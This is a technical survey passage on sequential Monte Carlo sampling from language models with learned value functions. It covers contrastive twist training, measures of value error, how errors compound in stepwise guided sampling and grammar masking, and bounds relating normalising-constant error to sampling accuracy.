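Zhao and colleagues chose this direction of the KL divergence because it heavily penalises a V̂ that underweights openings found in the target distribution, which SMC could not recover later. Multiplying V̂ by the same constant for all texts of a given length affects neither the loss nor resampling.

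#### The shortage of positive examples

The negative term is fairly easy to estimate by importance sampling, using openings drawn from the base model or the guided proposal. Estimating the positive term requires samples from the target, which the sampler itself is supposed to produce. Zhao and colleagues describe several ways around this problem.

Exact samples from the target are sometimes easy to get. For example, if the task is to write a passage that leads into a given ending, one can let the base model write a passage and then its continuation, and treat the continuation as the given ending. The passage is then an exact sample from the target for that ending. Rejection sampling also works when the base model succeeds often enough. Otherwise, one runs SMC with the current V̂ and weights the finished texts by the true φ. This is circular, because SMC with a poor V̂ produces few good texts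 to learn from.

Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) studied a case where this circularity hurts in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They tried to sample toxic stories from a small story-writing model, setting φ to a classifier's toxicity probability raised to the power β. At β = 1, rejection sampling kept 0.99% of stories, and their mean toxicity was only 0.378. At β = 10, the mean rose to 0.913, but the acceptance rate fell to 0.06%.

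Their remedy alternates between fine-tuning the base model on SMC samples, so that toxic stories become less rare, and retraining V̂ for the new model. To keep the target the same, they multiply φ by the ratio of the original model's probability to the new one's. The KL divergence from the target to the guided proposal without resampling fell from 7.971 to 7.030 after one round and 7.016 after two.

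These numbers suggest that the guided proposal was poor throughout, and the second round of fine-tuning barely helped. Because φ is at most 1 here, the KL divergence from the target to the original base model can't exceed the logarithm of 1/0.0006, about 7.4. So the first guided proposal, at 7.971, seems to have been further from the target than the unguided base model.

*Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports the same circularity for diffusion models, which refine a whole sequence over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. Early in training, the positive examples found using the learned twist were largely misaligned with the target. The method therefore uses Monte Carlo estimates of the reward to guide the search for positive examples throughout training.

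### What researchers used in 2025 and 2026

Regression on rollouts remains common. Rohatgi and colleagues used it to train small networks that take the language model's internal activations as input. For one bracket-matching task, they trained on 10,000 completions of a single opening. Contrastive learning is another method, which *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses to make bad outputs rarer.

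Some researchers design V̂ by hand. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) suggests, for example, rewarding partial sentences that already contain words typical of the desired grammatical construction. Its only strict requirement is that V̂ be nonzero for any partial text with at least one completion of nonzero weight.

For mathematics, many researchers use an existing process reward model, a network that scores partial solutions, as V̂. Golowich and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open model of this type, to guide a much smaller language model. They list two other popular choices for V̂, a language model's judgement of the partial text and a language model's log-probabilities. Neither is trained to approximate V*.

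Any off-the-shelf process reward model may differ from V*, because V* is the chance that a particular base model will finish a partial solution correctly, while the reward model gives that partial solution the same score whichever model has to complete it. For example, if a solution opens with a correct step that leads to a difficult calculation, a reward model that checks the step should rate it highly, but V* is close to zero if the base model nearly always gets the calculation wrong.

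The scale of the scores is also somewhat arbitrary. Golowich and colleagues varied the temperature at which the process reward model turns its outputs into probabilities, and each setting gives a different V̂ from the same network.

### Measuring the error of a value function

Theorists have used several measures of the error in V̂, and these can give very different results. For example, suppose that in a version of the three-letter problem, V̂ is exact except for unfinished strings that end in the letter a, where it is twice the true value.

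The strictest measure of error is a uniform bound, which requires V̂(s)/V*(s) to lie between 1/(1+ε) and 1+ε for every partial text s. Here the bound holds with ε = 1, since V̂ is never off by more than a factor of 2. A network trained on a finite sample is unlikely to satisfy such a bound with a small ε, because a large error on a single partial text violates it.

#### The average-case bound and chi-squared

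Rohatgi and colleagues also use an average-case bound. For each length t, it requires

E[V̂(s)/V*(s)] ≤ 1+ε and E[V*(s)/V̂(s)] ≤ 1+ε,

where both averages are over openings s of target texts. The first average detects values that are too high, and the second detects values that are too low. In the example, half of the target's strings of each unfinished length end in a, so the averages are (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and (1/2 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

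Golowich and colleagues measure the chi-squared divergence of π*_t from the intermediate target π_t. The two approaches are closely linked. By definition, the chi-squared divergence plus 1 is the average of π*_t(s)/π_t(s) over π*_t. Substituting π*_t = pV*/Z and π_t = pV̂/Z_t turns this into

(Z_t/Z) × E[V*/V̂].

The factor Z_t is the sum of p(s)V̂(s). If V̂ is zero wherever V* is zero, one can write each term as p(s)V*(s) × V̂(s)/V*(s), and dividing the sum by Z gives E[V̂/V*]. Therefore

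χ²(π*_t‖π_t) + 1 = E[V̂/V*] × E[V*/V̂].

In the example, the product is 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, so the chi-squared divergence is 0.125. If V̂ is positive on some hopeless openings, Z_t is larger and the left side exceeds the right.

Multiplying V̂ by a constant that depends only on length changes both averages but not their product, so chi-squared is a better guide to SMC's resampling than the uniform bound. For example, if V̂ is 1 for unfinished strings without a c and 0 for the rest, then at T = 100 it is about 4×10^17 times too high for the empty string, which makes the uniform bound useless. But every intermediate target is exactly right, so the chi-squared divergence is zero at every length.

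Rare underestimates can dominate the chi-squared divergence. If V̂ is zero on 1% of the target's openings and exact on the rest, the divergence is infinite, although SMC could still sample the other 99%. Golowich and colleagues therefore also use a coverage measure, the probability under the target that π*_t(s)/π_t(s) is at least some threshold M. In this example, this probability is 1% for any M of 1 or more.

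Contrastive twist learning minimises KL(π*_t‖π_t), which can be small even when the chi-squared divergence is huge. A low contrastive loss is therefore evidence that the intermediate targets are good on average, but it does not rule out rare, severe underestimates.

#### Bellman error

Bellman error compares V̂ with itself one step later and does not involve V*. Zhu and Lu require both z(s)/V̂(s) and V̂(s)/z(s) to be at most 1+ε for every unfinished text. In the example, z(s) is 1.5 times V*(s) except at the last step. Then z(s)/V̂(s) is 0.75 for strings ending in a and 1.5 for strings ending in b.

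A bound on the Bellman error implies a uniform bound, and vice versa, but the implied bound is looser in each case. Suppose the Bellman condition holds with some ε, and V̂ = φ on finished texts. One step before the end, z equals V*, so V̂ is within a factor 1+ε of V*. Each earlier step can multiply the error by another factor of up to 1+ε, so at length t it can reach (1+ε)^(T−t). In the other direction, if V̂ is always within a factor c of V*, then z(s) is within a factor c of V*(s), and hence within a factor c² of V̂(s).

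Bellman error also depends on the constant for each length. With the 0-or-1 value function above, z(s)/V̂(s) is 2/3 for every c-free string until only the last letter remains, even though SMC's intermediate targets are perfect. A large Bellman error therefore doesn't always mean bad samples. Only differences in the ratio between texts of the same length affect resampling.

### Why ordinary accuracy is not enough

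Standard regression theory guarantees a small average error on the training distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues show that three natural guarantees of this general kind are too weak for sampling.

Their simplest example is the one for additive error. Suppose the base model generates T random bits, and φ is 1 for a single secret string and 0 for all others. An opening of length t that matches the secret has exact value 2^−(T−t), and any other opening has value 0. Suppose also that V̂ is 0 for openings of length up to T/2 and exact for longer ones. Its largest error is 2^(−T/2), which is below 10^−15 for T = 100, so V̂ is very accurate by the usual standards of regression.

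But the additive error is tiny only because the values themselves are tiny, and V̂ doesn't help a sampler find the first 50 bits. V̂ is zero until the sampler has guessed more than half of the secret string, which takes on the order of 10^15 look-ups.

Measuring relative error avoids the problem of scale, but the error must be averaged over the right texts. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which all target texts begin with a run of zeros that the base model almost never writes. A single text has half of the target's probability, and V̂ contains no information about how that text continues. The average relative error under the base model is still exponentially small, because the base model rarely reaches the openings where V̂ fails.

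A small mean squared error in log V̂ is also not enough for efficient sampling, even if the error is small under both the base model and the target. In the construction that shows this, half of the target's texts start with 0 and then closely follow a secret string. V̂ gives every text that starts with 0 the high value that is correct only for the secret. This error is rare under the base model, which seldom starts with 0, and under the target, whose texts seldom depart from the secret after starting with 0. But V̂ contains no information about the secret. In this construction and the previous one, the sampler also has no access to the exact φ. Rohatgi and colleagues expect efficient sampling to remain impossible with that access, but they haven't proved this for the log-value case.

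Regression on base-model texts can control only the first of the two averages in the average-case bound. If V̂ is zero wherever V* is zero, the first average, E[V̂/V*], equals the base model's average of V̂ divided by Z. V̂ therefore can't be too high on average if its error on base-model texts is small relative to Z. The second average has no such link to the base model, so V̂ may badly undervalue an opening that is rare in the training data but common in the target.

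If V̂ is within εZ of V* on every partial text, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that V̂ + εZ satisfies the average-case bound with 2ε in place of ε. The new value is never below V*, so the second average is at most 1, while the first rises to at most 1 + 2ε. This correction requires an estimate of Z, such as the base model's success rate on the prompt. The accuracy condition is also demanding. If the base model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, even ε = 0.5 requires every value to be accurate to within 0.0005.

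### Errors in the terminal weight

All the errors so far are in the values of unfinished texts. These values cancel in a particle's total weight, so SMC can correct the errors as long as V̂ doesn't assign zero to an opening that has good completions. The number of particles needed may be extremely large.

An error in φ is different because it changes the target. If the sampler uses an inaccurate weight φ̂, adding particles brings it closer to the distribution proportional to pφ̂. Rohatgi and colleagues note that no method can converge to π* without access to the exact φ, including their own, which can delete steps and try again.

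Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. The checker accepts 2.98% of all answers, and about a third of those are correct. A perfect sampler for this φ̂ would therefore return a wrong answer about two times out of three. Improving the value function or adding particles would not change that. Halving the checker's false acceptance rate would raise the share of correct answers to about half.

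A single process reward model can make both kinds of error. While a solution is unfinished, the model's scores only steer the search, and the weights can correct errors in them later. If the correct answer is unknown and the same model also scores the finished solution, that score becomes φ̂. A flawed argument that the model overrates at that point keeps its inflated weight because no later step can correct it.

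## Why do small value errors add up when only one sequence is generated?

Stepwise guided sampling is the simplest way to use a learned value V̂. It generates one text without weighting or resampling. At state s, it draws the next step u with probability p(u|s)V̂(su)/z(s), where z(s) is the one-step normalising constant. The text follows the target distribution if V̂ is exact, but when V̂ is slightly wrong, dividing by z(s) can make the output distribution drift far from the target as texts get longer.

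### The probability of each text

Let s_0, s_1, …, s_T be the prefixes of a text x, from the empty text s_0 = ∅ to x itself. Multiplying the T next-step probabilities gives the probability that the method outputs x:

q(x) = p(x) × [V̂(s_1) × … × V̂(s_T)] / [z(s_0) × … × z(s_(T−1))].

The last value, V̂(s_T), equals φ(x), and p(x)φ(x) equals Zπ*(x). Pairing each remaining value with the constant of the same prefix leaves

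q(x) = π*(x) × Z/z(∅) × [V̂(s_1)/z(s_1)] × … × [V̂(s_(T−1))/z(s_(T−1))].

The factor Z/z(∅) is the same for every text, so the distortion comes entirely from the ratios V̂(s)/z(s). The sampler divides by z(s) to make the next-step probabilities sum to 1, and never multiplies by z(s) to compensate. If V̂ is high for a prefix s but low for everything that can follow it, then z(s) is small. Dividing by it scales the low-value continuations back up, so the sampler produces texts with that prefix too often. In SMC, the weight z(s)/V̂(s) cancels each of these ratios.

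Some value errors don't change the distribution of the generated text. If V̂/z is the same for all prefixes of a given length, the product is the same for every text. Since the probabilities q(x) must add up to 1, q then equals π*. In the three-letter problem, the value function that is 1 for strings without a c and 0 for the rest meets this condition, so sampling with it is exact despite its large Bellman error.

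Differences between prefixes can also cancel along a text. Suppose T = 3 and V̂ is exact except on "aa" and "ab", where it is twice the true value. Then V̂/z is 1/2 for "a" and 2 for both "aa" and "ab", so the product is 1 for every permitted string. If V̂ is wrong by the same factor on every next step from a prefix, the error has no effect, because the sampler only compares those steps with one another.

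### A 10% error in the three-letter problem

Rohatgi and colleagues use the three-letter problem to show how harmful errors build up. They take the exact value and multiply it by 1+ε for every string that ends in a. After any permitted prefix, the letters a, b and c then have relative weights 1+ε, 1 and 0, so the method picks a with probability (1+ε)/(2+ε). For ε = 0.1 this is 0.524, where the target has 0.5. (The error applies to finished strings too. With an exact φ, the last letter would be fair and the other T − 1 would keep their bias.)

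The letters are independent, so the number of a's in a string contains all the evidence about which distribution it came from. The total variation distances below use a normal approximation to that count's distribution.

| T | Average a's, target | Average a's, sampler | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 15.8 | 0.55 |
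| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The surplus of a's grows in proportion to T, while the random variation in their number grows only as √T. The distance depends on the ratio of the two, so it grows roughly as ε√T until it approaches 1. At T = 10,000, about 99% of the sampler's strings have more than 5,119 a's, compared with 1% of the target's.

None of these strings contains a c, so a developer who checked only that rule would find nothing wrong at any length. But the errors distort the distribution of outputs so much that at T = 10,000, at least half of the target's strings have at most about 1/85,000 of the probability they should have.

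### Values that lag behind the text

In a second example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the errors are larger and the learned value gives no guidance. The base model writes T random bits, and φ is e raised to the number of ones, which corresponds to a reward equal to the fraction of ones, with β = 1/T. Under the target, each bit is 1 with probability e/(1+e), about 0.73. The learned value V̂(s) is the true value of s with its last bit removed.

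This V̂ is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86. But V̂(s0) and V̂(s1) are equal for every s, so the sampler draws 0 and 1 with equal probability at every step. The penalised reward J is 0.5, and the maximum is about 0.62. At T = 100 the total variation distance from the target is already above 0.98.

The delayed values still contain the information needed to score each bit correctly, but one step late. Here z(s) equals the exact value of s, so the ratio z(s)/V̂(s) is about 1.46 after a 1 and 0.54 after a 0. SMC would use these ratios as weights, and a sampler that can delete steps could use them to backtrack, but stepwise guided sampling discards them.

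Trained value functions can lag in this way. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task in which the correct value at some positions is the parity of earlier bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even), which neural networks find hard to learn. At the next position, the parity can be read from the text, so the value is easy to learn. Partway through training, the networks were accurate at the easy positions but not at the hard ones. If a stepwise sampler guesses at every hard position, its chance of writing a correct text shrinks exponentially with the number of those positions.

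The lag was milder when a small transformer completed bracket sequences. For one opening, stepwise guided sampling was right about half the time, and its first mistake often came at position 4, 5, 6 or 8 of 17. The average learned value dropped quickly after the mistake, but by then the sampler could no longer undo it.

### How fast the error can grow

Zhu and Lu prove a general upper bound. If z(s)/V̂(s) and V̂(s)/z(s) are both at most 1+ε for every unfinished text s, then the total variation distance between the method's output distribution and the target is at most 2Tε.

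The proof follows the text one step at a time. Write q_t for the distribution of the first t steps that the method writes, and π_t for the intermediate target, which is proportional to p(s)V̂(s). Let r_t be the distribution proportional to p(s)z(s). If we draw s from r_t and add one guided step u, the factor z(s) cancels:

p(s)z(s) × p(u|s)V̂(su)/z(s) = p(su)V̂(su).

The result therefore follows π_(t+1) exactly. The method adds the same guided step, but to a draw from q_t. Applying the same random step to two distributions can't increase the distance between them, so

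TV(q_(t+1), π_(t+1)) ≤ TV(q_t, r_t) ≤ TV(q_t, π_t) + TV(π_t, r_t).

The last term, TV(π_t, r_t), still needs a bound. The distribution r_t is π_t reweighted by a(s) = z(s)/V̂(s). Let ā be the average of a under π_t. Then TV(π_t, r_t) is half the average of |a − ā|/ā under π_t. Both a and ā are within ε of 1, so this is at most ε/(1−ε), which is at most 2ε when ε ≤ 1/2. When ε is larger, the bound still holds because 2ε is above 1 and total variation distance never exceeds 1. Each step therefore adds at most 2ε to the error, and π_T is the target.

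The constant is larger than necessary. A tighter estimate of the same term, ε/(2+ε), lowers the total to about Tε/2. Zhu and Lu also conclude from the bound that the method gets meaningfully closer to the target only if ε is below 1/(2T), but an upper bound can't establish that. For example, the 0-or-1 value function has a Bellman error of 0.5 but samples exactly at every length.

#### Growth in proportion to T or to √T

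The bound grows in proportion to T, while the distance in the three-letter example grows as √T. The two results start from different assumptions about V̂. In the three-letter example, every estimated value is within a fixed factor κ = 1+ε of the exact value, and under that condition the distance can't grow faster than √T.

The error can be measured by the KL divergence from the output to the target, which is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. If all values are within a factor κ of exact, the log-odds between any two next steps are wrong by at most 2 log κ. The divergence at one step is then at most (log κ)²/2 by Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities. Over T steps the total is at most T(log κ)²/2, so the total variation distance is at most (√T/2) log κ. For κ = 1.1 and T = 100 this bound is 0.48, compared with the actual 0.19. Rohatgi and colleagues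 state a looser bound, T√(2 log κ), which for κ = 1.1 exceeds 1 by the third step.

A limit on the Bellman error is a weaker condition, because it allows the values at length t to be wrong by a factor of up to (1+ε)^(T−t). Suppose that V̂ is too high by this factor for every unfinished string that starts with a, and too low by the same factor for every one that starts with b. The Bellman error is then ε at every length. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the value of "a" is about 10% too high and the value of "b" about 10% too low. The method starts 54.9% of its strings with a, and its total variation distance from the target is 0.049, close to Tε/2. At T = 1,000 the distance is 0.38. In Rohatgi and colleagues' example, a V̂ with the same Bellman error would give distances of only 0.004 at T = 100 and 0.013 at T = 1,000.

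After the first letter, V̂ is wrong by the same factor for both permitted letters, so this sampler introduces no further error. The small one-step errors have already compounded in the value function before the sampler generates anything.

*ETS* (2026) has another bound that grows linearly with the number of guidance steps. The bound assumes the same guidance error at every step, but in practice the error may vary. *ETS* therefore warns against concluding that fewer, longer steps are always better, and that a single choice among complete texts would be best.

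### Values that are consistent with themselves

Errors in V̂ do not accumulate during sampling if V̂(s) = z(s) for every unfinished text s. If this holds but V̂ gives finished texts an incorrect weight φ̂, then V̂ is the exact value function of φ̂. Stepwise guided sampling then draws from the distribution proportional to pφ̂, with no further error.

Only a single reweighting of whole texts by φ̂/φ remains. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if V̂ is within a factor κ of the exact value, the total variation distance from the target is at most √(2 log κ) for any T. The tighter estimate used above lowers this bound to (κ−1)/(κ+1), which is 0.048 for κ = 1.1. The inconsistent value function in the three-letter example is also off by at most 10%, but the resulting distance from the target reaches 0.98 at T = 10,000.

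Regression does not generally produce self-consistent values, but a trained policy does. Here a policy is a second language model, π̃, fine-tuned from the base model p to approximate the target. Set V̂(∅) = 1 and, for each next step,

V̂(su) = V̂(s) × π̃(u|s)/p(u|s).

Averaging over u drawn from p gives V̂(s) times the sum of π̃(u|s), which is 1, so z(s) = V̂(s). Rohatgi and colleagues call V̂ an implicit value function. They suggest that its consistency explains why Liu and others found in 2024 that implicit values seemed to guide generation better than explicitly trained ones.

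The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because guided sampling with this V̂ is the same as sampling from π̃, and errors in the policy's next-step probabilities still multiply over the text. For example, a policy like the biased sampler above writes a with probability 0.524 and b otherwise. At T = 100, it writes the string of all a's about 105 times as often as it should and the string of all b's about 1/130 as often as it should. Its implicit value function is therefore wrong by a factor of more than 100.

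The same output distribution can thus be described using either an explicit V̂ that is off by 10% and whose error grows during sampling, or an implicit V̂ whose error is already very large but doesn't grow. Self-consistency helps only if training makes V̂ accurate on whole texts, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that implicit values may be harder to learn.

#### Combining several policies

Consistency is also easy to lose. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) predict the outcome of reinforcement learning on a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights α_k, and each policy π_k is optimal for its own reward, the new target is proportional to p times the product of the factors (π_k/p)^α_k. Sampling from this distribution over whole texts is intractable, so PoEM applies the formula to one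 token at a time and renormalises. Hamidieh and colleagues note that this is generally an approximation, because the normalising constants can depend on the text written so far.

Two policies with weights of 1/2 show the direction of the error. In this case

z(s)/V̂(s) = Σ √(π_1(u|s) π_2(u|s)), summed over the next tokens u.

The sum is 1 if the two policies assign the same next-token probabilities, and it shrinks as those probabilities diverge. If one policy gives two tokens probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is 0.6. Under token-by-token decoding, each step with this difference makes a text about 1.67 times too likely relative to a text on which the policies match at every step. This weakens the combined target's tilt towards texts that are probable under both policies.

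### Grammar masks

The most common form of stepwise guided sampling is token masking, where V̂ is 1 for valid prefixes and 0 for the rest. Software that needs a language model to produce valid JSON or SQL usually uses masking. According to *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), masking tools such as XGrammar and Outlines are built into widely used systems for running language models.

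They illustrate the distortion with a grammar for five-bit strings, in which a string either starts with 1 and continues freely or is 00000. If the base model picks bits uniformly, each of the 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17. Masking gives 00000 probability 1/2, because the first bit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces every remaining bit. The formula for q(x) gives the same answer. After the first 0, the base model has a 1/2 chance of writing a permitted bit at each of the four remaining steps, so z(s) is 1/2 at each step. Dividing by these four factors makes the string 16 times too likely relative to the others.

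In real text, the distortion can produce odd spellings. When Rohatgi and colleagues used masking to generate a story without the letter "e", one output contained "two hamburgars". As with "mortg" in Lew and colleagues' experiment, the rule excluded the natural continuation, and masking imposed no penalty for that. In another run, the sampler took 148,251 steps to finish a 16-token text. It redraws its candidate tokens whenever all of them contain an "e", so it had probably reached a prefix after which the model gave almost all its probability to such tokens.

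*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on small grammars whose correct distribution can be calculated. The paper calls the exact value of a partial text its future validity, meaning the probability that the base model will complete it validly. Masking is exact at a given step only if all the permitted tokens have the same future validity. For JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, masking Qwen3-8B produced total variation distances of 0.17 to 0.68 from the correct distribution. For balanced brackets of length 16, the unmasked model wrote a valid string only about once in ten million attempts, so masking had a lot to correct, and the distance was 0.996.

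These grammars are small and the bracket task is extreme, so we can't tell from these figures how far typical JSON output is from its target, but they show that the distortion can be large with a real model. Nie and colleagues also tested speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft tokens and a larger one check them. The check preserves the masked model's distribution, including its distortion. In 33 combinations of model and grammar, the outputs matched the masked distribution to within a total variation distance of 0.007.

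A better V̂ reduces the distortion without adding particles. Özgü and colleagues train a small model on 1,000 unmasked completions per grammar to predict, from the parser's current state and the candidate token, whether the finished output will be valid. Multiplying the masked probabilities by these predictions lowered the KL divergence by a factor of four to five on average, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking alone.

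Looking only one token ahead helps much less than computing the exact value. In one of Nie and colleagues' bracket tests, one-token lookahead reduced the total variation distance from 0.418 to 0.359, while the exact value reduced it to 0.014. On some JSON formats, one-token lookahead increased the distance. Exact values are available only for simple grammars. Nie and colleagues prove that computing future validity for general context-free grammars is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

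## How does error in the estimated normalising constant change what SMC samples?

SMC uses weights to correct the distortion that builds up in stepwise guided sampling, and applies them through resampling. Each resampling step divides the particles' weights by their sum, which is random, and this division introduces a separate error. The size of that error depends on how far Ẑ, a run's estimate of the normalising constant, tends to be from the true Z.

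### A random divisor biases the output

A problem with one step and two outcomes is enough to show the effect. The base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and φ is 1 for a 0 and 2 for a 1. Then Z = 1.5, and the target writes a 1 with probability 2/3. With two particles and the base model as proposal, the possible runs are:

| Particles | Probability | Ẑ | Chance that the run outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
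| 0 and 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |

The estimate Ẑ averages 1.5, which is the true normalising constant. But the sampler outputs 1 with probability 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/4 = 7/12, which is less than the target probability of 2/3.

The shortfall arises because SMC divides each particle's weight by the total, and a 1, which has twice the weight of a 0, also adds more to that total. On average, a particle that drew a 1 gets 7/12 of the total weight and a particle that drew a 0 gets 5/12, so the ratio is 1.4 instead of 2, and SMC's samples are biased towards the base model.

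SMC returns one output per run whether Ẑ is high or low. Weighting each run by its Ẑ would remove the bias, because the average would then be (1/2 × 1.5 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 2 × 1)/1.5 = 2/3.

### From the error in Ẑ to the error in the output

Let ν(x) be the probability that a particular run outputs the text x, given its final particles and weights. Let μ(x) be the average of ν(x) over all runs, which makes μ the distribution that SMC samples. The proof that Ẑ is unbiased also gave E[Ẑ ν(x)] = Z π*(x). Since Z is a constant, E[Z ν(x)] = Z μ(x). Subtracting the two gives

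Z (π*(x) − μ(x)) = E[(Ẑ − Z) ν(x)].

The absolute value of the right side is at most E[|Ẑ − Z| ν(x)]. Now sum over all texts. The probabilities ν(x) add up to 1 in every run, and the sum of |π*(x) − μ(x)| is twice the total variation distance, so

TV(μ, π*) ≤ E|Ẑ − Z| / (2Z).

Golowich and colleagues build their analysis of SMC on this inequality. If Ẑ is off by 20% on average, the output distribution is within 0.1 of the target. In the two-outcome example both sides equal 1/12, so no general inequality of this form can be tighter.

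In other problems the inequality is very loose. In the three-letter problem with T = 100, 20 particles and the base model as proposal, the right side is about 0.6. The true distance is at most the chance that a run fails, about 3 in 100 million, because successful runs sample the permitted strings uniformly. The equation before the inequality shows why the two differ so much, since an error in Ẑ matters only if it tends to occur with particular texts. In the three-letter problem Ẑ depends on how many particles avoided c, which doesn't make any permitted string more likely than another.

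### Following the estimate through a run

Using the inequality requires a bound on E|Ẑ − Z|. Golowich and colleagues get this bound by splitting the error into one piece per step.

The proof of unbiasedness used the running estimate Ẑ_t and the particles' weighted average A_t(g) of a function g. Here the function is ρ(s) = V*(s)/V̂(s), the correction that turns a learned value into the exact one. Define

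F_t = Ẑ_t × A_t(ρ).

At the start, F_0 = V̂(∅) × Z/V̂(∅) = Z. On finished texts ρ = 1, so F_T = Ẑ. In between, F_t is the average final Ẑ over all the ways in which the run could continue from its current particles. It acts as a forecast that each step revises, and given the past, the expected revision is zero. Probability theorists call such a sequence a martingale. The total error is the sum of the revisions:

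Ẑ − Z = (F_1 − F_0) + (F_2 − F_1) + … + (F_T − F_(T−1)).

#### The size of one revision

Suppose the proposal is the base model. A particle that grows from s to su gets the weight V̂(su)/V̂(s), and multiplying by ρ(su) gives

Y = V*(su) / V̂(s).

So F_t is Ẑ_(t−1) times the plain average of N values of Y. Given the past, these are independent draws from one distribution, provided that SMC resamples with independent draws at every step. Their common mean times Ẑ_(t−1) is F_(t−1). The revision is therefore Ẑ_(t−1) times the sampling error of an average of N draws, and its expected absolute size is at most

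Ẑ_(t−1) × √(D/N),

where D is the mean of Y² given the past.

The next task is to average this over all possible pasts. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E[Ẑ_(t−1) √D] ≤ √( E[Ẑ_(t−1)] × E[Ẑ_(t−1) D] ).

Both averages on the right contain Ẑ_(t−1) only to the first power, so the unbiasedness result gives their exact values. E[Ẑ_(t−1)] is Z_(t−1), the average of V̂ at length t − 1 under the base model. E[Ẑ_(t−1) D] is the average of V*(su)²/V̂(s) under the base model.

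Now let C be the action-level coverage, the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of a single next step. This factor is V*(su)/V*(s), so V*(su) is never more than C V*(s). Replacing one of the two factors V*(su) by this limit and averaging the other over u leaves at most C V*(s)². The remaining expression, Z_(t−1) times the base model's average of V*(s)²/V̂(s), equals Z²(1 + χ²_(t−1)). Here χ²_t is the chi-squared divergence of π*_t, the target's distribution over openings of length t, from the intermediate target π_t. The result for one step is

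E|F_t − F_(t−1)| ≤ Z √( C (1 + χ²_(t−1)) / N ).

#### Adding the steps

Summing over T steps and dividing by 2Z bounds the total variation distance. Golowich and colleagues drop the factor of 1/2 and use √(1 + χ²) ≤ 1 + √χ² to state the bound as

TV(μ, π*) ≤ √(C/N) × (T + √χ²_1 + … + √χ²_(T−1)).

If no χ²_t exceeds some number χ², there is a simpler form, TV ≤ √(T² C (1 + χ²)/N).

The bound requires V̂ to be accurate only on average over the target's openings. According to Golowich and colleagues, earlier theory gave comparable results only when the error of V̂ was uniformly bounded.

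Statisticians had been reducing both C and χ² for years without this theorem. Learning better twists brings the intermediate targets closer to π*_t, which lowers χ². The same proof works for a proposal q if C is defined as the largest ratio of π*(u|s) to q(u|s), so a better proposal lowers C. For the guided proposal, this ratio is close to 1 when V̂ is accurate.

### What the bound explains about practice

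Suppose that T = 100, C = 2 and χ² = 1. To guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.1, the simpler form requires 100² × 2 × 2/0.01, or four million particles. Keeping the factor of 1/2 would lower this to one million. Golowich and colleagues used 32 particles in most of their experiments. With 32 particles and the same C and χ², the simpler form exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance, at T = 3.

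The bound is probably less useful for real models than for this example. If the base model gives a word probability 1/10,000 and the target gives it 1/2, C is at least 5,000. Golowich and colleagues describe the worst-case coverage in their tests as extremely large and essentially impossible to compute, and the chi-squared divergences in those tests were much larger than the number of particles.

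So the theorem doesn't explain why a few dozen particles are often useful, but it does explain why SMC can succeed on long texts where importance sampling fails. With C = 2 and T = 100, importance sampling from the base model may need as many as 2^100 samples, about 10^30. The number of particles SMC needs grows only as T², so a text twice as long needs four times as many. This comparison assumes that C and χ² stay fixed as T grows, which depends on the value function.

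Much of the bound's looseness comes from adding the absolute sizes of the revisions, as if they all moved Ẑ in the same direction. The revisions of a martingale are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and their sum would typically grow as √T instead of T. But using this to tighten the bound requires bounding the average of Ẑ_(t−1)², which can be very large.

### Rare but severe value errors

A few severely undervalued openings can make χ² infinite and the bound useless. Golowich and colleagues therefore prove a second version, which uses their coverage measure instead. For any threshold K ≥ 1,

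TV(μ, π*) ≤ T √(KC/N) + Σ P(π*_t(s)/π_t(s) ≥ K),

where the sum runs over the unfinished lengths t = 1, …, T − 1, and each probability is for an opening s drawn from π*_t. In words, openings that the intermediate target underweights by a factor of K or more count as lost, and all the others count as if they were underweighted by K.

The proof splits each Y at a cap proportional to KC. The part below the cap lies between 0 and the cap, so its mean square is at most the cap times its mean, which leads to the square root. The part above the cap has a mean absolute deviation of at most twice its mean. Weighted by Ẑ_(t−1), that mean is at most Z times the probability that a text from the target has a badly undervalued opening.

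Suppose V̂ is zero on 1% of the target's openings at one length and exact everywhere else. With K = 2, C = 2 and T = 100, four million particles reduce the square-root term to 0.1, and those openings add only 0.01.

If V̂ stays zero on all longer versions of the same openings, the sum includes the same 1% up to 99 times, even though SMC loses those texts only once, and the bound is again nearly useless. A better analysis compares SMC with the target restricted to the other 99% of texts. This restricted target is at distance 0.01 from the full one, and V̂ has no errors on it that affect resampling.

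For a fixed K, the sum does not shrink as N grows. When V̂ is positive wherever it needs to be, one can raise K along with N so that both terms go to zero. Golowich and colleagues treat C in the same way. Their most general version replaces the worst-case coverage with a threshold and adds the probability that a step from the target exceeds it. This helps with language models, where a few surprising words can make the worst-case coverage very large.

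### An exact value function still leaves an error

If V̂ is exact, every χ²_t is zero, but the bound is still T√(C/N). Golowich and colleagues show that part of this dependence on T is real when the proposal is the base model.

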